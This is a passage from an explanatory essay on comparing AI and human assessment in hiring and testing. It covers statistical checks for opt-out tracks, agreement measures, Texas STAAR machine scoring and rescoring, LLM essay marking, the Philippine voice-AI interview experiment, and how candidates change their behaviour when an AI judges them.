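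Another option is to interview a sample of people again on the other track, which survey researchers call a re-interview. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data* (Klausch, Schouten and colleagues, 2017) simulated several ways of using re-interviews to correct for mode effects. How well most of the corrections worked depended on how the errors arose, but one did well in every scenario. Applicants, unlike most survey respondents, have a strong reason to prepare better answers for the second interview, so the company would have to vary which track came first.

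All of this becomes easier if everyone also does a common task, such as replying in writing to a customer's complaint. The task can serve as the matching test, and the more it resembles the job, the better it will match people. The company should have people do it before they choose a track, so that a discouraging interview can't affect how they do. The marker should be a person who doesn't know which track each candidate is on, because if an AI marks the task, people who opted out are still being evaluated by AI.

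Recruiters and the AI could also score the same interviews. Recruiters can score a sample of AI interviews, but the AI can't score interviews with people who opted out of AI scoring unless they agree to an audit that doesn't affect their own result. Those who agree may again differ from those who refuse.

### Showing that a gap is small

If the company runs one of these checks and finds no significant difference between its tracks, that does not show they are comparable, because a small study will usually find no significant difference even when there is a large one. As *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no test on a sample can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A test can show that a difference is too small to matter, if someone first specifies how small that is.

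An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two results is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the usual procedure. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound for negligible differences, then tests separately whether the true difference could lie below the lower bound or above the upper one. If the data rule out both, the two results are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

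Suppose the company sets its bounds at −1 and 1 on the ETS scale and finds a gap of 0.3 with the same standard error of 0.58 as before. The gap is far from statistically significant. But the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.65 to 1.25, past the upper bound, so the company has not shown that its tracks are equivalent. If the estimate stayed at 0.3, the company would need nearly twice as many applicants to show equivalence.

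In ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, a question stays on the test unless there is enough evidence against it, so bad questions can survive when the sample is small. Casabianca and Lewis (2018), in *Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis*, adapt equivalence testing, which requires evidence that a gap is small, to the Mantel-Haenszel statistic. Gnambs and Nusser (2019) instead required evidence that a gap exceeded a threshold when they compared students from German special schools and ordinary schools on a reasoning test. The ETS rule for category C also requires this, and Zwick found that it often misses unfair questions even in large samples. When applicants can opt out, using an equivalence test instead of a threshold test shifts the burden of proof from applicants, who would have to show that the tracks differ, to the employer, who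 has to show that they don't.

The result then depends heavily on the bounds. In studies of back pain, researchers may take 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest difference that matters, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Job interviews have no obvious counterpart. A bound of 1 on the ETS scale would let a company call its tracks equivalent even if nearly 10 more applicants in every 100 pass on one of them, and rejected applicants might not agree that this is too small to matter. The test also means little if the company picks the bounds after seeing the data.

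### When few people opt out

Every one of these methods suffers when few people opt out. Suppose the true pass rates are 40 percent on the AI track and 50 percent on the human track, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent level. It needs a sample large enough that

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 ÷ AI-track applicants + 0.25 ÷ human-track applicants) = 0.10².

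Here 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variances of a pass on each track.

| Share who opt out | Applicants needed | Of whom opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 770 | 385 |
| 20% | about 1,200 | 240 |
| 5% | about 4,100 | 205 |
| 2% | about 10,000 | 200 |

To detect a 10-point gap in pass rates, the company needs about 200 people on the human track, however many are on the AI track. To detect a 5-point gap, it needs about 800. If both tracks have a pass rate of 50 percent, it needs about 900 people on the human track to show with an equivalence test that the rates are within 5 points of each other. That would take about 18,000 applicants if one in 20 opts out. Matching people on a good common task would reduce these numbers somewhat.

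Dana's employer had 300 applicants. If 15 of them opted out, its estimate of the gap between tracks could be off by 26 percentage points in either direction, and a million more AI interviews would reduce that margin only to 25 points.

Small samples have limited survey and testing researchers in similar ways. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues calculated that their 352 respondents were too few to detect most small effects, and that even an unlimited number could not have revealed a small selection effect on voting, because the main survey of 1,294 people was too small. In an example from Linacre's *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram*, a gap between a group of 100 and a group of 1,000 has to reach about 0.94 on the ETS scale to be significant. Awuor (2008), in *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection*, found that the standard methods missed moderate gaps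 in simulations with small samples and one group ten times the size of the other.

Random assignment and double scoring can use large samples, because a company can split its volunteers evenly and score as many recordings as it likes. If the differences between recruiters' and AI scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 90 recordings are enough to detect an average difference of 0.3. But both methods cover only people who accepted the AI. The two-stage trial also covers people who would opt out, but it magnifies errors when there are few of them. If 5 percent of applicants would opt out, the last step in estimating their average score is to divide by 0.05, so an error of 0.05 points in the average AI score of all applicants becomes an error of 1 point in that estimate.

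A company can get a larger sample by collecting data for longer or combining several jobs. Checking each job separately is risky, because with 20 jobs and a 5 percent significance level, the company should expect one false alarm even if the tracks are identical. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* similarly notes that when an exam has few flagged questions, a good share of the flags may be due to chance.

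A software supplier could soon gather thousands of opt-outs by pooling those of all its clients. The AI might be much the same for every client, but the recruiters would differ. If half the clients had lenient recruiters and half had strict ones, the pooled gap between tracks could be close to zero, which would be wrong for every employer in the pool.

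## Do AI and human assessors give the same work the same score?

A company or exam board can have humans and AI score the same essays, CVs or interview recordings and compare the results, without waiting for anyone to opt out. This compares only the scoring, so it doesn't show how a candidate interviewed by AI would have answered a human recruiter's questions.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a person and two scoring engines mark five essays from 1 to 5.

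| Essay | Human | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same score from the engine and the human marker, is 60 percent for engine A and 80 percent for engine B. But engine B gave the best essay the lowest mark, so most people would prefer engine A.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes the size of each disagreement into account. It squares the differences, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, and compares the result with what chance would produce:

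QWK = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Engine A's average squared difference is 0.4, against 2.8 for random pairing, so its QWK is 0.86. Engine B's average squared difference is 3.2, against 4.0 for random pairing, so its QWK is 0.2.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether one marker gives higher scores on average. It is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Engine A's SMD is 0 because it scored the worst essay one point too high and the best one point too low, and these errors cancel out in the average. Engine B averages 2.2 against the human's 3, an SMD of about −0.6.

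Testing organisations often judge these numbers by thresholds that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer set out in 2012, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues summarise in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023). The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, because at a correlation of 0.7 the machine's scores account for about half the variation in the human ones. The machine's QWK with a human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The SMD should be smaller than 0.15, but a difference close to that limit can still be noticeable. If half of all applicants passed with human scorers, 44 percent would pass with a machine that marked everyone 0.15 standard deviations lower.

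The benchmark is the agreement between two human raters, because there is no independent record of the score an essay deserves. Disagreement between raters also limits how closely a machine's scores can correlate with one rater's. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.7, even a perfect estimate of the average score many raters would give each essay would correlate with any one rater's scores at only √0.7, or about 0.84. A machine whose scores correlate at 0.7 with one rater's is therefore about as good as a second rater on this measure.

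This benchmark is easier to meet when the human assessors disagree with each other. If two recruiters reach a QWK of only 0.50, a machine can score 0.41 and be within 0.10 of that, although it would fail the 0.70 rule. Agreement with humans also doesn't show that the humans are right. Researchers at Monash University, for example, found that AI assessment predicted later employment better than recruiters did.

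Casabianca and colleagues found that the usual statistics can mislead. On one test question, the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would normally be good enough for live use. But its scores were a poor guide to the average rating an answer would get from many human raters, with only a quarter less error than guessing the same average score for every answer.

### Essay scoring before language models

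Project Essay Grade (1966) used features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a person would give. ETS's e-rater later used a larger set of linguistic features. Such features can predict human scores because good essays also tend to be longer and more varied. But *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which automated systems matched human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary instead of the qualities the test was supposed to measure.

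In April 2012, Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, presented a paper claiming that machines graded essays as well as expert humans did. The university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in its press release (Perelman, 2024).

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compares the automated scoring program e-rater with human raters on essays from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The two gave most groups similar scores, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China higher than people did, and essays by African American test-takers lower. Memorised template passages may explain part of the Chinese result, since they can be fluent but barely address the question.

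ETS limited the damage by using e-rater to check a human score, much as Virginia Tech now uses its AI. An employer with an AI track doesn't have this protection because no human scores the people who take it, so any gap between groups would directly affect their results.

### Language models as markers

Language models can mark an essay from written instructions, without training on thousands of marked examples. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies of how well they do this, from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most studies reported values above 0.30. Researchers most often tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. Of the 65 studies, 55 used language-learning tasks and only seven looked at essays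 testing subject knowledge.

University work seems harder for models to mark. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared model and human scores on student essays in higher education. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the two ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so the models agreed with human raters no more than expected by chance.

Corsi and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. In March 2026, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model and tested it on the other 608. The highest QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

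No model agreed best with the human markers at every university. GPT-5.4's marks were closest to the markers' at Cambridge and furthest from them at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low, even though GPT-5.4 was instructed to avoid bunching its marks in the middle. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably help, because they all had the same error. The models also rewarded linguistic features more than the human markers did.

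The models in these results saw no examples of marked work, which is how lecturers typically use them. A university that supplied examples might get better agreement. The three universities kept only one agreed mark for each assignment, so Corsi and colleagues had to take their human benchmark from other studies.

There is less evidence on spoken answers. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a language model rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of training, the experts agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.45 to 0.64. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. An employer could reasonably use the model in place of a second expert, but its scores would not be precise.

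The model may still treat some speakers differently. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom. The two groups' scores differed, even after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in language. If they are right, an employer can't remove it by deleting names from transcripts. The study didn't establish whether recruiters reading the same transcripts would also have scored the two groups differently.

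### Machine scoring and rescoring in Texas

Texas has much more data than any of these studies. Its scoring engine imitates how people mark the state's school exams, and people check a random sample of the engine's work without seeing its scores. Menchaca reports that the state estimates scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, covers 9.7 million answers. On short answers, the engine gave the same score as a person 87 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed 85 percent of the time. Exact agreement was lower on essays, at only 49 to 61 percent, although the QWK between engine and human was between 0.81 and 0.92. On one tenth-grade essay, which earned up to 6 points for ideas, the two scores matched half the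 time, differed by one point 38 percent of the time and by at least two points 12 percent of the time. The QWK for that essay was 0.87 and the SMD was only 0.05.

The agency also broke the results down by gender, race, family income and whether a student was still learning English. The average SMD across several questions was no more than 0.05 for each group, so the engine did not show the kind of gaps that Bridgeman and colleagues found with e-rater. This may be because Texas retrains its engine on answers from the current exam. However, a few results on individual questions were worse. One two-point question missed the agreement target for boys, and one missed it for English learners.

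The engine sends answers to human graders when its confidence in a score is low. On short answers of this kind, exact agreement between engine and human was 15 percentage points lower than in the random sample, while agreement between two people was only 6 points lower. People therefore grade more of the difficult answers, which may help explain why they had first graded 42 percent of the answers whose scores rose on request in 2026, although they grade only about a quarter of all answers.

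San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that about one in five of that year's rescoring requests led to a higher score, and that less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading answers changed score. The two figures are compatible because only the answers that schools sent back were rescored.

Chance could produce a rate like one in five. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains that rescoring can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a person and the engine give the same score to half of all essays, and the person is equally likely to score each of the others higher or lower than the engine does. Rescoring a random batch would then raise about a quarter of the scores, even if the engine were fair on average.

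In 2025, the Dallas school district sent back about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent came back with higher scores, nearly 40 percent of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, about 70 percent of rescored third-grade tests went up. Districts pay $50 for every test whose score doesn't change, so they have reason to pick those that look wrong, but a 4-point difference is still a serious disagreement.

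School districts had also sued the state over computer scoring and lost that July. The judge wrote that rescoring could show whether the scoring engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

### CVs and cover letters

When an employer uses AI to screen job applications, an applicant's result can depend on which AI they used to write theirs. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) matched real CVs to ten real job advertisements, with 50 candidates for each job. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from the CV, the letter or both, producing 414,000 evaluations.

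The evaluators ranked the candidates in much the same order, with an average correlation of about 0.91. They also agreed to some extent on which models wrote the best letters. Every evaluator marked down letters from the two small models that an applicant can run for free on a laptop. These preferences became much weaker when the evaluators also saw the CV.

To test whether the preferences could make someone lose a place, the researchers ranked each job's 50 candidates on their CVs alone. They gave the top 25 a letter from one model and the bottom 25 a letter from another, then counted how many of the top 25 dropped out of the top half. Even when one model wrote every letter, an average of 8.2 percent did, or about two of the 25. The worst combination was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the free models, for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones. It displaced a further 7.3 percent,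 or 1.8 of the 25. With some evaluators and pairs of letter-writing models, the extra loss reached 3.2 candidates.

That is a worst case, because in practice strong applicants won't all use the weakest tool. Candidates also counted as "qualified" if the evaluator itself had placed them in the top half based on their CVs, and none of them had actually applied for these jobs. The study had no human recruiters, so it can't show whether opting out would help a candidate with a badly written letter. Recruiters may dislike the same letters, or they may dislike the polished ones.

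Some software gives identical work different scores, as both Manatal and Talenteria did with CVs in Privacy International's tests. Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV ten scores, two of them below the cut-off, so in 16 of the 45 possible pairs, more than a third, one copy of the CV passes and the other fails. Pagan and colleagues got steadier results from the language models they used, whose repeated scores for the same application typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

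Consistent scores across groups don't show that an assessor judges well either. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms with fictitious CVs. Several seemed relatively unbiased by race and gender because they couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### How consistent are people?

Defenders of AI scoring reply that human scorers are inconsistent too, and they have plenty of evidence. Corsi and colleagues cite studies of British university marking in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory psychology units, and from 0.47 to 0.72 when pairs of markers scored exam answers without seeing each other's marks. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.67 with the Cambridge marks is within the range for human markers. At the other two universities, the models' results were near the bottom of the range or below it. In Texas,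 two trained people gave an essay the same rating on one part of the marking guide only 60 to 74 percent of the time.

Human assessors also disagree with their own earlier marks. In a British study that Philip Hartog and Edmund Rhodes published in 1935, each of 14 examiners marked the same 15 history papers twice, at least a year apart. In 92 of the 210 cases, the examiner gave a different verdict (fail, pass or credit) the second time.

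So Dana, who got a 7 from one recruiter, might have got a 6 from another, or from the same recruiter on another day. Her 7 is therefore not the true score against which to judge Omar's 6.5 from the AI. But equal amounts of disagreement can have different consequences. When recruiters differ by chance, adding a second recruiter's score partly cancels out the errors. If an AI underrates people who speak slowly, it underrates every slow speaker it scores, and having it score the interview again won't help. A different AI may not help either, since the three models that marked the British assignments all made the same error. Recruiters can also share prejudices, which a second recruiter won't correct.

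### Agreement near the pass mark

A small difference in scoring matters most to people close to a cut-off. At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests sent for rescoring received higher scores, and seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it. In Arlington, Texas, 38 schools received higher scores after rescoring, and some of their state ratings rose from F to D, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

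Averages hide this because most people are not near the cut-off. Suppose human and AI scores both follow the same bell curve, so that neither is more generous overall, and the pass mark is the average score. In this case QWK equals the correlation, r, and the share of people who would pass with one scorer and fail with the other is

arccos(r) ÷ π.

This comes to 25 percent of everyone assessed with a QWK of 0.7, the usual minimum, and is still 14 percent with a QWK of 0.9. The table shows how the risk depends on a person's distance from the pass mark.

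| Human score above the pass mark | Chance that the AI fails them (QWK 0.7) | Chance that the AI fails them (QWK 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5% | Almost 0 |

A second human who agreed with the first as closely as the AI does would reverse just as many decisions, but might not reverse them all in the same direction. Suppose human markers give an average of 62 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI always moves the mark halfway towards 62, so an essay that a person would give 76 gets 69. The average squared difference between the human and AI marks is 25, against 125 if the marks were paired at random, so the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.80. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is 0 because the two averages are equal. The AI comfortably meets the thresholds of at least 0.70 for QWK and at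 most 0.15 for SMD.

British universities award a first for marks of 70 or above. The human markers would give a first to 21 percent of students and the AI to only 5 percent, because work must be worth 78 from a human marker to get 70 from the AI. An essay that a person would fail with 30 gets 46 from the AI and passes. If the university let students opt out, the strongest would benefit from asking for a human marker and the weakest from staying with the AI.

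## Do people perform differently when an AI assesses them?

Dana might have performed differently if a voice agent had interviewed her instead of a recruiter, and rescoring her interview would not reveal that. Psychologists started measuring these mode effects when tests moved from paper to computers.

### From paper to screen

In 1993 the psychologists Alan Mead and Fritz Drasgow pooled studies of ability tests that people had taken both on paper and on a computer. On power tests, which give most people enough time to try every question, scores on the two versions correlated at about 0.97 after a correction for chance errors. On speeded tests, which set easy questions but allow too little time to finish, the correlation was about 0.72. If the pass mark were the average score, about 8 percent of people would pass one version and fail the other on power tests, compared with about 24 percent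 on speeded tests. Chance errors would raise both figures.

Speed alone may not explain the difference. In *Equivalence of conventional and computer presentation of speed tests*, people worked through clerical tests much faster on a computer than on paper, but their scores on the two versions correlated highly. The correlation fell when the computer version changed the task.

A high correlation between two versions of a test shows that they rank people in nearly the same order, but everyone may still score lower on one of them. For example, PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, moved from paper to computers in 2015, and Germany's results in maths and science fell between 2012 and 2015. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* used a 2014 field test to show that the questions in reading, maths and science were harder on a computer than on paper. If the effect was as large in the main test,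 then without it German results would have held steady in maths and science and risen slightly in reading.

Moving a test from paper to computer can lower some people's scores more than others'. *Remote Testing of Reading Comprehension in 8-Year-Old Children* (Gnambs and Lenhard, 2023) reviews analyses that found reading scores 0.25 to 0.54 standard deviations lower on computers than on paper. In German state tests, low-achieving students had the largest loss. In another study, only six of 35 reading questions showed a significant effect.

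Gnambs and Lenhard's own study found much smaller differences. They compared 1,590 German children who took a reading test on paper at school, on a computer at school, or on a tablet or laptop at home. A few questions worked differently from one condition to another, but the overall scores barely changed. A small difference between home and school appeared only among children with below-average reading skills. The children were not assigned to the conditions at random, and the home and school groups came from two separate samples, weighted to match on characteristics such as age and sex. The study also left out children with dyslexia or special educational needs, who might have been the most affected.

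The size of the mode effect depends on what the task demands and who is doing it, so an employer can't correct its AI scores by subtracting a standard amount. Replacing a recruiter with a voice agent also changes the task, since part of an interview is holding a conversation with the interviewer.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The best evidence on AI interviewers comes from the customer-service hiring experiment that Jabarian and Reshidi used to study choice. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the whole design. PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for American and European companies, received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, a computer randomly assigned 13,557 to a human recruiter and 40,103 to a voice agent called Anna. The remaining applicants could choose between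 the two.

Recruiters and the voice agent, Anna, worked from the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. Each AI call began with a statement that Anna was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then used the interview and test results to decide whether to offer the applicant a job.

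*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of their 2025 paper, reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. In the 2025 version, recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person.

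| Of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

Applicants interviewed by the AI received about one more job offer per 100 applicants, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6. In a survey of the company's recruiters, 36 percent had predicted that the AI group would get fewer offers, and only 15 percent had predicted more. In both groups, about 82 percent of the people who started work were still there after a month. The AI group had more people in work at that point because more of them had started.

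The gap of one in 100 is also a net figure. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, three would get an offer only with the AI interviewer and two would get one only with a recruiter. The gap would still be one in 100, although the choice of interviewer would change the result for five. Dana therefore can't learn from the experiment whether she would have done better with the AI.

### What happened in the interviews

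In Jabarian and Henkel's transcripts for 34,109 applications, the AI covered a median of nine topics and the recruiters five. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The AI may not have been more thorough, though, because recruiters often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough, and the AI did this much less often. Interviews that met the researchers' definition of comprehensive were only slightly more common with the AI, at 42 percent against 39 percent.

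Some AI interviews also went wrong in ways that human interviews can't. In 5 percent of the AI transcripts, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in another 7 percent the system failed. The offer rate of 9.73 percent already reflects these losses because it includes everyone assigned to the AI. If 12 percent of the whole group had one of these problems and none of them got an offer, the rate among the rest was about 11 percent.

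The applicants who refused are the closest group in this part of the experiment to people who opt out, except that they had been assigned to an AI without a choice. Nobody knows how they would have done if they had continued. A similar employer that offered a human interviewer might recover some good candidates from the 5 percent who refused, but its overall results would then be weaker evidence about the AI interview alone.

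The 2026 version of the paper stresses consistency. It argues that human recruiters vary in how they conduct interviews, which adds noise to what the employer learns, and that the AI reduces this variation while still responding to each applicant. If so, the AI track may be more reliable, which would help strong candidates and hurt weak ones. To check this, the company would have to interview the same people more than once or have several recruiters score each interview.

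### What else changed with the interviewer

For applicants who came in person, recruiters had to record an interview score from 1 to 3. They gave an average of 2.01 after AI interviews and 1.90 after human ones. About the same share of applicants got a 3 in both groups, so the difference came from a larger share getting a 2 instead of a 1 after AI interviews.

The experiment does not establish that people interview better with an AI, because it changed both the interviewer and how recruiters learned about the applicant. Recruiters scored their own interviews after taking part in them, but judged the AI's interviews from a recording and a transcript. A recruiter who has just sat through an awkward conversation may mark it down more than one who reads it later. Recruiters also knew which kind of interview they were judging.

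Recruiters also used the scores differently. After their own interviews, an applicant whose interview score was one standard deviation higher was about 9 percentage points more likely to get an offer. After AI interviews, such an applicant was only about 4 points more likely to get one, and the English test counted for more. When Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for the recruiter, the job and other factors, the figures for the interview score were 10 and 7 points, a smaller drop. The change was concentrated among recruiters who had said in a survey that they considered interviews more important than tests.

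This is a problem for an employer that tries to compare the tracks by interview score. Even if it adjusted the scores so that a 2 meant the same on both tracks, recruiters could undo the adjustment by trusting one track's scores less.

Among people interviewed by phone who went on to start a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter, because recruiters took longer to start reviewing the AI's interviews.

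The test results make it less likely that the AI group had better applicants. The group averaged slightly lower in English, 3.15 out of 6 against 3.24, and about the same in reasoning. Only people who had completed the interview took the test, so the small gap in English may reflect who completed it. The additional offers must have come from the interviews or from how recruiters judged them.

Jabarian and Henkel also found that applicants had more back-and-forth exchanges with the AI than with recruiters, asked it fewer questions, and made fewer of the small sounds, such as "uh-huh", that show a listener is paying attention. In human interviews, applicants with more exchanges were more likely to get offers, and those who asked more questions or made more of these sounds were less likely to. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that "AI changes how information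 is expressed in the interview".

The transcripts show that people talk differently to an AI, and this evidence doesn't depend on the recruiters' opinions. Whether they perform better is less clear. Recruiters cut short interviews with unsuitable applicants, so a long exchange may result from seeming suitable rather than cause it. Applicants also have little reason to make encouraging sounds such as "mm-hm" to software, so a difference in how often they do so may not reflect performance.

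Outcomes after hiring are better evidence that recruiters weren't simply more generous to the AI group. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been less likely to start work or stay a month, and they weren't. The 2026 version found no loss of productivity either. However, a month is a short time in an industry where, by American estimates, as many as 60 percent of workers may leave within a year.

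A fairer test of the interviewer would have recruiters score recordings of both the AI's interviews and other recruiters' interviews. In this experiment, the only human interviews recruiters reviewed were ones they had conducted. The results are still useful to a company considering the same change to its whole hiring process, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the applicants.

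After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG as Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year research partnership. Jabarian and Henkel disclose this and say that the company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. They also registered a plan before the experiment began (Jabarian and Henkel 2025, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*), which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis later. Still, all the results come from one company, and a replication at another company by researchers with no ties to it would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

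### Presenting yourself to an AI

People may also behave differently because of what they think an AI is looking for. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Typically, they told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a person would, then asked both groups to describe themselves. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

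In one study, people rated their analytical approach on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 among people who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People try to look better to any assessor, but here the increase over the no-assessment average was more than twice as large for an AI as for a person.

The researchers traced the effect to a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. To test this, they asked some participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than those who expected a human. An employer using the same software could therefore change applicants' answers by changing what it tells them about the assessor.

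The effect could change who gets a job. In the study with the 7-point scale, some participants answered twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI and once for a human. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27 percent of participants would have qualified only with the AI. This figure should be read with caution. Scores averaged 0.48 points higher with the AI, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so many people's scores changed by much more than the average, and some fell. Part of that variation would have occurred even if people had answered twice for the same assessor. A cut-off close to the average score also changes the outcome for many people whose answers change only a little.

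The researchers recruited most of their participants through Prolific, an online research platform. In some studies people imagined an application, and in others they ranked eight attributes to compete for a real place in a research pool. Both methods measured how people described themselves, not how well they performed. The evidence from real job applicants is more limited. When the researchers advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, applicants who expected an AI rated themselves 4.41 on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7), compared with 4.02 for those who expected a recruiter. However, the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on the platform. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring assessment. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was judging them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour,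 but the correlation was only 0.12.

If Omar is interviewed by an AI for a customer-service job, he could hurt his chances by playing down his intuition, because the employer may want someone who can tell when a caller is upset. Dana, talking to a recruiter, would be less tempted to play hers down. The employer might then see a difference in personality that comes partly from what the two of them believed about their interviewers.

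The effect is smaller when a human makes the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would assess the first stages but a human would make the final decision, people presented themselves as less analytical than under AI assessment alone, though still more than under human assessment. Every applicant who spoke to the AI in the Philippines was told that a person would decide, so any such shift may have been smaller there than in a fully automated process.

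### Working for an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. Workers could earn a dollar for every caption in the top 30 percent. Because the bonuses depended on rank, a worker who thought the AI was an easier marker had no reason to put in less effort.

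Workers with an AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each one. They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, versus 10 percent for the other group. Pasting suggests outside help, though it doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot. If an employer sets a written task on both tracks, people on the AI track could use more outside help even if the rules are the same for everyone.

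ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, whichever judge the worker had expected, and they disagreed about which group's captions were better. ChatGPT gave the group that expected an AI an average of 6.05 out of 9, against 6.32 for the other group. The students slightly preferred the group that expected an AI, by 5.07 to 4.97, partly because they gave higher grades to captions with pasted text.

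Almog and colleagues point out that when captions are the same length, both sets of judges rate the work done for an AI lower, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. But the workers wrote more because they expected an AI judge, so comparing only captions of equal length removes part of that judge's effect. An employer receives the captions at their full length. Comparing those, a company with human markers would conclude that AI assessment had slightly improved the work, while a company using ChatGPT as its marker would conclude that it had made the work worse.

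One possible reason for the difference is motivation. Workers rated how happy a high score from their assigned judge would make them, and those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those with an AI judge. If motivation explains the results, the effect may be different in a job interview, where the reward is much larger than a dollar.

### Speech, accent and disability

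A voice agent must turn speech into text before it can respond. Jabarian and Henkel list background noise, speaking speed, accents and intonation among the things it must handle. If it mishears an answer, it may ask the wrong follow-up question, and a recruiter reading the transcript later may blame the applicant for the confusion. Applicants who stammer, or who read captions before replying, may also pause so long that the software treats their answer as finished.

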